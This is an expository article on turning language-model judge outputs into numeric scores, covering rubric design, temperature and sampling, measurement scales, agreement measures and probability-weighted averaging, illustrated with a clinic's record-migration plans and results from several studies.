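# Getting numeric scores from language-model judges: scales, reference examples, randomness and calibration

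## What it takes to turn a verdict into a number

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates a text, such as an answer to a question, a plan, or a description of an outcome. Developers use judges to score other models' outputs during training, to rank competing systems, and to let software choose between options without waiting for a person. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) attribute much of the demand for judges to the cost of expert grading, a major expense in many evaluations of AI on workplace tasks.

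A language-model judge can easily write a remark such as "sound, but leaves no time for testing." That helps a manager, but a training algorithm or a program that has to pick one option needs a number. Getting that number takes several steps, and a designer's choice at any of them can change the result.

Suppose a small clinic uses an AI assistant for office work. The manager has written down the goal of moving all patient records to the new software by Friday without cancelling any appointments. The assistant has drafted three plans. Plan A moves all the records on Thursday night. Plan B moves a batch every evening from Monday and keeps the old system running in the meantime. Plan C gives the job to a contractor who can't start until Thursday. A judge scores each plan on how well it meets the goal, and the assistant carries out the plan with the highest score.

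### From prompt to score

The judge's prompt contains the goal, one plan, and a rubric. The rubric consists of the criteria the judge should apply and level descriptions, each of which defines one point on the scale. The clinic's rubric might define 1 as "misses both the deadline and the appointments", 3 as "meets one of the two", and 5 as "meets both with time to spare". The prompt also sets the scale (whole numbers from 1 to 5) and the output format (the number alone, say, or a short explanation followed by the number). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's input as a single string that joins the rubric, the context, the question, the item and the list of allowed labels. The model processes all of it together, so a change in layout or phrasing can change the score, just as a change in the plan can.

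Judge prompts differ in how fully they explain the scale. A template in *VoirDire* (2026) for scoring research papers from 1 to 10 describes some levels in words (1 is a strong reject, 5 is marginally below acceptance) and leaves 2, 4, 7 and 9 for papers that fall between two descriptions. Most of the experiments in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) give the judge a numeric range without explaining what the points mean. The output format can also change the verdict. Camuffo and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to judge one proposition, that business model A is better than business model B, as a yes-or-no question, on a five-point scale, and as a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini answered "No" almost every time in the first format but leaned towards "Yes" in the other two.

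Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give it, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

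where zᵢ is the token's logit, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities.

Suppose that for plan B the token "4" has a logit of 2, the token "3" has a logit of 1, and every other token has a logit low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so "4" gets a probability of 0.73 and "3" gets 0.27. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap between the logits, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.38. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a temperature close to zero puts all the probability on the most likely token, and a very high one spreads it evenly. Temperature never changes which score is most likely. The probabilities over the allowed scores form the judge's score distribution, and the most likely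 score is its mode.

The software still has to get one number out of this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so plan B gets a 4. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 plan B gets a 4 in about 73 runs out of 100 and a 3 in the rest. If plan A reliably gets a 3, the two plans tie in roughly a quarter of the runs. Many evaluators set the temperature to zero to avoid this variation. Camuffo and colleagues still saw probabilities shift between identical runs at that setting, which they attribute to hardware and floating-point arithmetic. The software can instead average the allowed scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives plan B 3.73.

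Judges often write an explanation before the score, and the score distribution then depends on the explanation they happened to write. A score such as 85 can also take more than one token. Greedy decoding picks tokens one at a time, so it may miss the most likely score.

The last step is parsing, in which a program finds the number in the judge's output. Parsing sometimes fails, and the rule for handling failures affects the result. *VoirDire* discards ratings that are missing, unreadable or out of range. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead assign the minimum score of 1 when they find no valid score token. If the judge's reply on plan B were garbled, the first rule would drop the plan from the comparison and the second would give it the lowest score. Either way, the assistant would pass over what may be the best plan,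 but only the second rule would record a score that looks like a real verdict.

### Ranking, measuring and passing a threshold

The clinic's assistant can use the scores in three ways, and each needs something from them that the one before does not.

Ranking only requires putting the available options in the right order. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how a judge can fail at this even when its scores look good overall. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Within a single prompt the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the highest-scored answer captured just 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. The overall correlation was higher because some prompts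 draw better answers from every candidate and the judge's scores reflected this, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Ties made choosing harder still, because the judge used only about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to two-thirds of the pairs of comparable answers. Likewise, a judge that can tell easy goals from hard ones doesn't help the assistant if it gives all three plans a 4.

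Measuring how much better one plan is than another takes more than ranking them. If plan B requires an extra week of overtime at the clinic, the manager wants to know whether going from plan A's 3 to plan B's 4 is a large improvement or a trivial one. The same issue arises in training whenever the update depends on the size of the scores and not just their order.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard vocabulary for this difference. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to their numbers leave them as informative as before. An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of the hardness scale for minerals, carries only order, so any transformation that preserves the order is harmless. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, and the only harmless changes have the form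 x′ = ax + b with a positive a, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. As a practical test, Stevens suggested squaring the values. If the scale still serves its purpose afterward, it is not an interval scale.

The distinction bites as soon as anyone takes an average. Suppose the judge scores the two halves of the clinic's goal separately. Plan A gets 5 for the deadline and 1 for the appointments, and plan B gets 3 and 4. Plan B wins on the average, 3.5 to 3. Squaring every score preserves the order on each half, but now plan A wins, 13 to 12.5. If the scores carry only order, nothing favours the first calculation over the second. (Had plan B scored higher on both halves, no order-preserving change could have reversed the result. The danger lies in trade-offs.)

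Researchers disagree about how much to worry. Stevens thought that means of ordinal data were strictly improper, and wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he conceded that they often lead to useful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his categories to guide the design of statistical software, because doing so fails to answer long-standing criticisms and ignores decades of work in data analysis. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes the stricter side for language-model judges, arguing that leaderboards that treat ordinal scores as interval data can get the direction of an effect wrong, and that collecting more data does not help.

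A test against a fixed threshold depends on where the scores fall on the scale. The manager might tell the assistant to go ahead with any plan that scores 4 or more and to ask her about the rest. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, similarly passes any answer that earns at least 50 of 100 raw points. Such a test does not require equal steps along the whole scale, but the cut-off has to stand for the same quality in the judge's scores as it does for the people who set it. Correct order and correct differences between scores do not guarantee this.

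Lyu and Thompson illustrate the gap with a worker who has paralegal experience and rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale where 7 means acceptable. A judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 reproduces the order perfectly but accepts none of the three summaries the worker accepts. They also compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from the workers' own occupations. Twenty-five configurations put at least 60% of response pairs in the workers' order, counting a tie as half. Yet the share of responses that a configuration rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, against 61.1% for the workers. GPT-OSS-120B came within 0.12 points of the workers' mean but still overstated the acceptable share by 17 percentage points, because its scores bunched near the threshold. Each response had only one worker's rating, so part of the disagreement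 over order may be noise in the human data, though random noise would not, on average, push a judge's mean up or down.

### Measures of agreement

Experiments on judges use several measures of agreement with human raters, and the same judge can score very differently depending on the measure. Suppose people rate plans A, B and C at 4, 5 and 3, while the judge rates them 3, 4 and 2. The table shows each measure for these six numbers.

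| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau) | How closely two orderings match, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical | 1.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | One minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level | 0.55 |
| Intraclass correlation | The share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters or noise | 0.67 |
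| Mean squared error | The average squared gap between the judge's score and the human one, which makes large misses count heavily | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | The share of items on which the two scores are identical | 0% |

The table uses the interval version of alpha and the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation would give 1.00 because it doesn't count a constant offset between raters as disagreement.

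The intraclass correlation is often used to measure how closely a panel's members agree with each other, not whether they are right. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), panels of language models scored 0.969 when rating the similarity of sentences, close to the human panels' 0.978. When rating the quality of summaries, the models scored 0.573 and the people 0.930.

A judge can also have a large average error but little average bias. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared judge designs with human ratings of toxicity. Of the designs that used a 1-to-7 scale, 97% missed the human rating by more than half a point on average, but only 20% scored more than 0.2 points too high or too low overall, so most of them erred in both directions.

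The choice of measure also affects which number to take from the score distribution. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) describe a product review that a model rates one star with probability 0.3, three stars with probability 0.3 and five stars with probability 0.4. If those probabilities are right, five stars is the most likely to match exactly, three (the median) minimizes the expected absolute error, and 3.2 (the mean) minimizes the expected squared error.

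### Four views on how to get the number

One approach is pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees each item alone and gives it a single score against a written rubric. Most of the effort goes into the rubric. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pointwise scoring as particularly important when an application needs an absolute judgment, as in grading a student's solution.

Another approach keeps the rubric but averages over the whole score distribution. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), for example, always computes its scores this way instead of using only the most likely number.

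Advocates of pairwise comparison show the judge two items at a time, ask which is better, and fit a scale to the many answers instead of asking for separate scores. The fitted scale has no natural zero or unit, so, as Lyu and Thompson point out, it isn't enough on its own to determine whether an item clears a threshold.

The remaining approach is to assume that raw scores will be off and correct them against human ratings. The correction can be a mapping from judge scores to human scores, or a statistical model with a term for each judge's severity, which is its consistent tendency to score lower or higher than people do. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends a model with such a term, so that a system doesn't rank higher just because its judge was lenient.

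A team could combine these approaches, for example by averaging over probabilities and then correcting the result. Their supporters disagree about what the raw number means. If the judge's scores follow the numerals on the scale more than the rubric's words, better wording will help little. Showing the judge sample answers with their scores might make its scoring more consistent, or might pull every new score towards the samples' scores. Plan B scored 4 in one run and 3 in the next, which could be noise to average away or a sign that the plan is borderline. A judge may also score plan A above plan B but pick plan B when comparing the two directly, and someone then has to decide which verdict to believe. Plan A might also have a one-in-five chance of losing a day's records. Weighing that risk requires utilities, which are numbers whose expected value ranks uncertain options correctly, and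 whether a judge's scores can serve as utilities is an open question.

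## The case for one score against a written rubric

Pointwise scoring takes one call to the judge per item. Scoring 100 plans takes 100 calls, while comparing every plan with every other takes 4,950, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, though a team can use a sample of the pairs instead. New items also leave existing scores unchanged, so if someone at the clinic drafts a fourth plan, the judge only has to score that one. The practice goes back to MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) describes the MT-Bench judge as grading single answers from 1 to 10.

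A program can also check a single item's score against a threshold. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chat assistants misuse what they have stored about a user, for example by letting memories of someone's schooling affect the answer to a medical question. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 for severity, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. Each of these test cases gets three replies and fails if any one of them does. Anyone can add another model to the 18 in the study without changing the existing results. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a threshold, in this case to decide which answers to release. It uses answers of known quality to find a cut-off that keeps the expected loss from bad releases under a chosen limit. Software then releases each new answer, withholds it or refers it onward according to one number.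 The guarantee on expected loss depends on new answers coming from the same population as those used to set the cut-off.

The last advantage is that anyone can read the rubric to see what earns points, and dispute it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three human readers mark 30 Korean essays against 16 criteria worth 100 points. Essays by language models scored 18.35 points higher on average than students' essays. Because every point belongs to a criterion, Park and Han could trace 44.7% of that gap to two criteria, correct spelling and a suitable register. The students had the highest average for creative content. A teacher who cares more about creativity than spelling can see which criteria to object to, which would be much harder if the readers had only said which essay was better.

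### Building the prompt

The template that Yamauchi and colleagues use gives the judge a rubric and a reference example that scores 5. The judge writes feedback first, then a marker and a whole-number score.

A rubric for the clinic's plans could look like this:

| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The last records move after Friday | The last records move on Friday, with no time to repeat a failed step | All records have moved before the clinic opens on Friday |
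| Appointments | A failed transfer would force the clinic to cancel appointments | A failed transfer would delay some appointments | Staff can open every record as usual, whatever happens to the transfer |

Below it, the prompt would include instructions for the judge to use 2 and 4 for plans that fall between two descriptions, give its reasons for each criterion in one sentence, and put both scores on the last line in a fixed format.

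Suppose plan B's last batch moves on Friday evening. That matches the middle description for the deadline, so the plan gets a 3. Because the old system keeps running, a failed batch wouldn't cancel or delay any appointments. But staff would have to look for records in two places, which is not quite "as usual", so the plan gets a 4 for appointments. The manager can check both scores against the table without knowing anything about language models.

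Yamauchi and colleagues measured how much the parts of a prompt contribute by comparing a judge's scores with human ones on a benchmark with handwritten criteria for each task. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.666 with the human scores. The correlation fell to 0.591 without the criteria, 0.638 without the reference example, and 0.487 without either. Removing both lowered Llama 3.1 70B's correlation more, from 0.641 to 0.346. Yet GPT-4o's scores were as consistent across five runs without the criteria (an alpha of 0.909) as with them (0.908), so a judge can score consistently while applying its own standards.

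Descriptions of the middle scores seem to matter less. Describing only 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five scores, so a team short of time should write those two descriptions first.

The prompt can ask for reasons before or after the score, but only reasons that come first can influence it. In the same study, asking GPT-4o to reason first raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 when it had neither criteria nor a reference example, but only from 0.664 to 0.666 when it had the full rubric. Newer judges often reason internally before they write anything, and more internal reasoning may not help either. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tested ten such models on marking answers as correct or incorrect, and switching them from medium to low reasoning effort affected neither their accuracy nor their leniency.

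Small slips in the output instructions are easy to make. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reprints a judge prompt from an earlier study that first asks how good a response is on a scale of 0 to 10 and then asks for a rating from 1 to 10. Negative criteria are riskier. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, that a response meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response consisting only of follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the response did not meet the criterion, but its verdict was that it did. Software that reads only the verdict would miss this error, so it is safer to word every criterion so that "met" means "good".

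### One overall score, several scores or a checklist

The judge can give the plan one overall score, score each criterion and combine the results with stated weights, or answer a list of yes/no questions, with software adding up the answers. The designer has to set the trade-offs between criteria in advance if they are scored separately, while an overall score leaves those trade-offs to the judge.

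Under the rubric above, plan A gets a 5 for the deadline but a 1 for appointments, because a failure on Thursday night would leave Friday's patients without records. Plan B wins with equal weights, as in the earlier example, but plan A wins if the deadline counts for more than 60% of the total. It is better for the manager to choose that percentage herself, even if she would rather not.

A checklist hides the same choice in its questions. Suppose the clinic asks whether all the records move by Friday, whether there is time to repeat a failed step, whether the clinic could see every patient if the transfer failed, and whether staff have to look in only one system. Plan A gets three yeses and plan B gets two, so plan A comes out ahead, because counting yeses gives looking in two systems the same weight as cancelling appointments.

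Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real data in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Experts had given chatbot responses an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about each part of the instruction. GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with the experts' at a Kendall's tau of 0.536. Its checklist answers agreed with theirs at 0.464 when it answered one question per call, but at only 0.167 when it answered them all in one call. In the single call, it leaned heavily towards "yes". Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the unweighted share of yeses does worse because some parts of an instruction matter more than others. The experts' own checklists and overall scores agreed at only about 0.53 to 0.55, which suggests that the two forms measure partly different things even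 when people fill them in.

Results on student essays were more mixed. For one essay task, whose overall rubric combined many complicated decisions into one score, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better on four of five separate criteria than on the overall score. For two tasks with simpler rubrics, it agreed with people better on the overall score than on most of the separate criteria. Splitting a rubric seems to help when the overall score depends on many complicated decisions, and asking about each criterion in its own call usually helps too. But separate calls reduce the savings that made pointwise scoring attractive.

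A checklist also needs a rule for criteria that an answer partly meets. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested judges on reports by research assistants, with and without a middle verdict between met and not met. Judges agreed with people about 20 percentage points more without it, as measured by macro F1, which gives each possible verdict equal weight. Some of the gain is arithmetic, since random guessing also scores higher with two verdicts than with three. Judges must also still decide borderline cases when there is no middle verdict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with expert annotators. When the experts found that a plan violated a rubric item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but overall they were stricter than the experts, probably because they interpreted partial fulfilment differently. A designer who wants a plain yes or no should therefore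 specify how fully an answer must meet a criterion to get a yes.

### Rewriting the rubric

If a rubric's main strength is that people can read and revise it, revising it should bring the judge closer to human raters, and sometimes it does. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared a bare instruction with a short prompt containing three examples and a long one that also described the points of the scale and gave scoring principles and more examples. For toxicity, the judges' agreement with people rose from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941, and their average bias on a 1-to-7 scale fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points. For sentiment, agreement stayed at about 0.96. People disagreed more about toxicity, so there was more for the prompt to explain. Because the long prompt changed several things at once, the gain can't be credited to the descriptions of the scale's points alone.

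Detail can also change which mistakes a judge makes. When judges in the same study marked answers as correct or incorrect, detailed prompts rarely affected accuracy but cut the share of errors that favoured the answer by 28.9 percentage points. A judge can therefore be equally accurate with two rubrics but accept many more bad answers with one of them.

Huynh and colleagues added context and three examples to their essay rubrics and scored each criterion in a separate call. GPT-4o's agreement with people improved on every criterion, in one case from 0.439 to 0.554. For Llama, most of the improvement came from the separate calls, and the examples and context slightly reduced agreement on some criteria.

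Han and Kim tried to improve rubrics without any human ratings. An editor model split each rubric into smaller criteria, five judges from three companies applied them, and the editor rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha. Their agreement with experts changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Presenting the rubric as a list of smaller criteria did not by itself detectably improve agreement with people, and neither did having the editor rewrite it once without information about the disagreements.

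Their explanation is convincing. The editor can get the judges to agree on an ambiguous clause by choosing one reading, but has no way to know which reading the human raters had in mind. Suppose the clinic's rubric said "minimal disruption" and the editor clarified this as "no change to staff working hours". All five judges might then give the same score, even though the manager meant disruption to patients.

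Results that only show judges agreeing with each other call for caution. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, judges first scored answers on a few broad qualities and then against a fixed checklist for each question. The rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82, a large improvement in consistency, but the study didn't test agreement with human experts, which remains for later work. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions made scores steadier across versions of a prompt, which is useful but doesn't show that the scores are right.

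The human raters' background knowledge may matter more than the rubric's length. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges came closest to human raters when a level description referred to something visible in the text, and fell short when the meaning of a level seemed to depend on background knowledge. For example, the score for an English learner's essay may reflect how it compares with other learners' essays, but a judge given only that essay has no others to compare it with. The study's data could not separate this explanation from others, such as a tendency to avoid top scores. Still, this explanation is consistent with Han and Kim's advice to use disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then clarify them with the raters' original instructions or a small set of human labels.

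### When the scores bunch together

Pointwise scores tend to cluster on a few values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. On the 15 essays used for comparison with the examiners, every score it gave was 3.5 or 7.5, while one examiner used marks from 4 to 10. Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was in converting the analysis into a number. Other judges give mostly high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10 and rejected answers only slightly lower, which produced many ties.

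Defenders of pointwise scoring can reply that bunching depends on the judge. When *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, Qwen3 models' scores clustered near 10, while GPT-OSS models used much of the range. Bunching is also less harmful for pass/fail decisions than for ranking. If the pass mark is 5, a judge that only ever gives 3.5 or 7.5 is good enough, provided it gives 7.5 to the items that should pass and 3.5 to those that should fail.

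Adding up several criteria also creates more possible values. Two criteria scored from 1 to 5 give nine possible totals, and ten yes/no questions give eleven. But a criterion that is too easy doesn't help tell essays apart. In Park and Han's study, the human readers gave full marks for spelling in all 72 of their ratings of essays by language models, so the spelling score could not separate one model's essay from another's. The remedy is a more demanding description of the top level, whether a person or a model does the scoring.

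A scale can also have fewer points. Before settling on a scale, Pulipaka and colleagues tried rubrics of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judges, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast. The table shows how often the judges agreed exactly, how often they agreed after scores were grouped into broader bands, and how widely their scores spread relative to the length of the scale.

| Points on the rubric | Exact agreement | Agreement within bands | Normalised spread |
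|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 55.2% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 46.7% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 43.3% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 63.3% | 0.088 |

Pulipaka and colleagues chose the 5-point rubric, which did best on all three measures. The test is worth running before a large evaluation, and few teams publish theirs, but it is weak evidence. Exact agreement is easier to reach with fewer options, and when the scores are grouped into bands, the lead over the 10-point rubric shrinks to two samples out of 30 (70.0% against 63.3%). The test also didn't include human ratings. They checked agreement with those separately when they picked the final judge, Kimi-K2-Thinking, which matched the median human score exactly on 56% of 50 samples. For the part of the benchmark that tests helpful uses of memory, they used only three levels (failure, partial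 success and success) because people found finer distinctions hard to confirm.

Larger comparisons with human ratings give conflicting results on the best scale length. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* pooled several kinds of task and found the strongest agreement between people and judges on a 0-to-5 scale and the weakest on 0 to 10. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found errors of 0.44 points on fine scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100), slightly smaller than the 0.55 on its two seven-point scales. Its human ratings were averages over 10 or 15 people, so they could take values such as 3.4 that a judge limited to whole numbers can't match.

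## The case for using the probabilities of all the scores

A language-model judge computes a probability for every score it could give, even if it writes only whole numbers. Supporters of probability-weighted scoring argue that using only the written score loses most of this information, and that averaging all the allowed scores, weighted by their probabilities, recovers it.

Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts two new versions of plan B. One moves the last batch of records on Thursday evening, and the other moves it on Friday morning. The judge's most likely score is 4 for both, but the probabilities around it differ:

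| Version | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Friday | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

For the Thursday version, the weighted score is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.2. If the assistant saw only the printed scores, which are tied, it would have to choose at random, even though the judge gave a 5 more probability than a 3 for this version and less for the other. When the probabilities are available, the assistant can break the tie without extra calls or changes to the rubric.

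### The G-Eval formula

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced this weighting for judging summaries and chatbot replies. Their prompt contains the task and the criteria, and the model adds its own list of evaluation steps before it fills in a form with a score. They noticed two problems with the printed scores. One number often dominated, such as 3 on a five-point scale, which left little variation to compare with human ratings. The judges also usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Their remedy was the probability-weighted score:

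score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

This works as long as the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. In practice, a judge also gives some probability to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides by the total probability of the allowed scores:

score = Σₛ s × p(s) / Σₛ p(s)

Without this step, the Thursday version would get 3.78 instead of 4.2 if a tenth of the judge's probability went to other tokens. The *Guide* then divides the result by the highest possible score to get a number between 0 and 1, but this turns the lowest score on a five-point scale into 0.2. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 would turn it into 0.

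On a benchmark of news summaries, weighting scores by their probabilities raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with human ratings (Spearman's rho) from 0.346 to 0.401. For GPT-4 the gain was much smaller, from 0.502 to 0.514, and Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute the fall to ties. Tau counts a pair that the judge ties as neither right nor wrong, whereas weighted scores rank one summary above the other in almost every pair. A comparison of the two kinds of score can therefore depend on which correlation a study reports.

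### Why an average can be the best single number

The mathematical argument for the average depends on how the designer measures error. Let Y be the score that a human rater would give, treated as uncertain, and let μ be its mean. If the software reports the number r, the error is Y − r, which equals (Y − μ) + (μ − r). Squaring this and taking the expected value gives

E[(Y − r)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − r)²

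because the cross term averages out to zero. The software can't change the variance of Y, but it can reduce the last term to zero by reporting r = μ. The mean is therefore the best report under squared error.

Under exact match, the chance that a reported score r succeeds is the probability that Y = r, so the most likely score is best, as in the earlier product-review example. In the Thursday version, reporting 4 would match the human score 60% of the time, with an expected squared error of 0.40. Reporting 4.2 would lower the expected squared error to 0.36 but would never match a rater who uses whole numbers. Greedy decoding is therefore a sensible choice for exact match, but Lukasik and colleagues object to using it for everything else.

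They also point out that the mean gives the best ranking when the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order is proportional to the gap between their true scores. In their tests, PaLM-2 models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and they averaged 16 sampled answers, weighted to imitate a lower temperature. For the largest model, the root mean squared error fell only from 0.628 to 0.610, but a measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.905 to 0.961. Gains in accuracy shrank as the models grew, sometimes because larger models spread their probability less widely.

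All of this assumes that the judge's probabilities match the real chances of each human score. Lukasik and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that pretraining minimises a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. But developers train chat models further for other purposes, so the defence is weaker for a typical judge.

### How often the average ranks answers better

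Wang and colleagues compared the mean score with the most likely score on two sets of paired answers for which people had marked the better one. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human judges agreed. The four model judges were GPT-4o, two small general models and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging. They scored each answer alone, scored both in one prompt, or named the better answer, each with and without first writing a brief explanation. A correct choice counted as one point and a tie as half a point. Across these settings and the different parts of the data, the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases.

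The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, when the judges scored each answer alone from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Most likely score, after an explanation | Mean, after an explanation | Most likely score, no explanation | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
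| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Most of the advantage comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean was higher for the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie already counts as half correct, breaking the ties adds about 3.7 percentage points, almost the entire gap between 84.0 and 88.0. By the same calculation, it accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points for Llama. Where the most likely scores didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

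Lengthening the scale did little to help with ties when the most likely score was used. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o still tied on 20% of the pairs and Llama on 24%, and neither became more accurate. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, and rounding the result to a whole number worked much better. On the long scale, rounded averages reached 86.5% accuracy for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama, within a percentage point of the unrounded averages. A team that needs whole numbers can therefore still use the probabilities.

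The average also hides how the probability is spread. A plan that gets a 5 with probability 0.80 and a 1 with probability 0.20 averages 4.2, exactly like the Thursday version, but the manager may not want to treat them alike. Wang and colleagues tried a cautious variant that subtracts a measure of downside risk from the mean:

σ₋ = √E[max(μ − X, 0)²]

Here X is the judge's uncertain score and μ is now its mean, so only scores below μ count. The Thursday version drops from 4.2 to 3.79, while the riskier plan drops to 2.77. In the tests, this variant raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench it made almost no difference. The gains are too small to justify the extra complexity when the aim is only to rank chatbot answers. The variant makes more sense for a choice like the clinic's, where the harm from a bad outcome could far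 exceed the benefit from a good one.

### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

The table gives some reason to doubt the common advice to have the judge explain its reasoning before scoring. Removing the explanation made the mean more accurate by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the four judges, but the most likely score by only 1.4 points. When the judges gave scores and the software averaged them, skipping the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases.

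According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because writing an explanation narrows the score distribution. Before it writes anything, the judge may give substantial probability to both a 3 and a 5. Once it has written "the plan leaves no time to repeat a failed step", the score has to fit that sentence, and most of the probability moves to one number. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the score fell from about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation to about 0.3 with one. With the narrower distribution, the average added much less information beyond the single most likely score.

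The study tried only one way of asking for an explanation in each setting, and a better prompt might do less harm. Without explanations, the manager can't see why a plan lost points. The judge can write its explanation after the score, but the explanation will then justify the printed score without accounting for the probability that the judge gave to the other scores.

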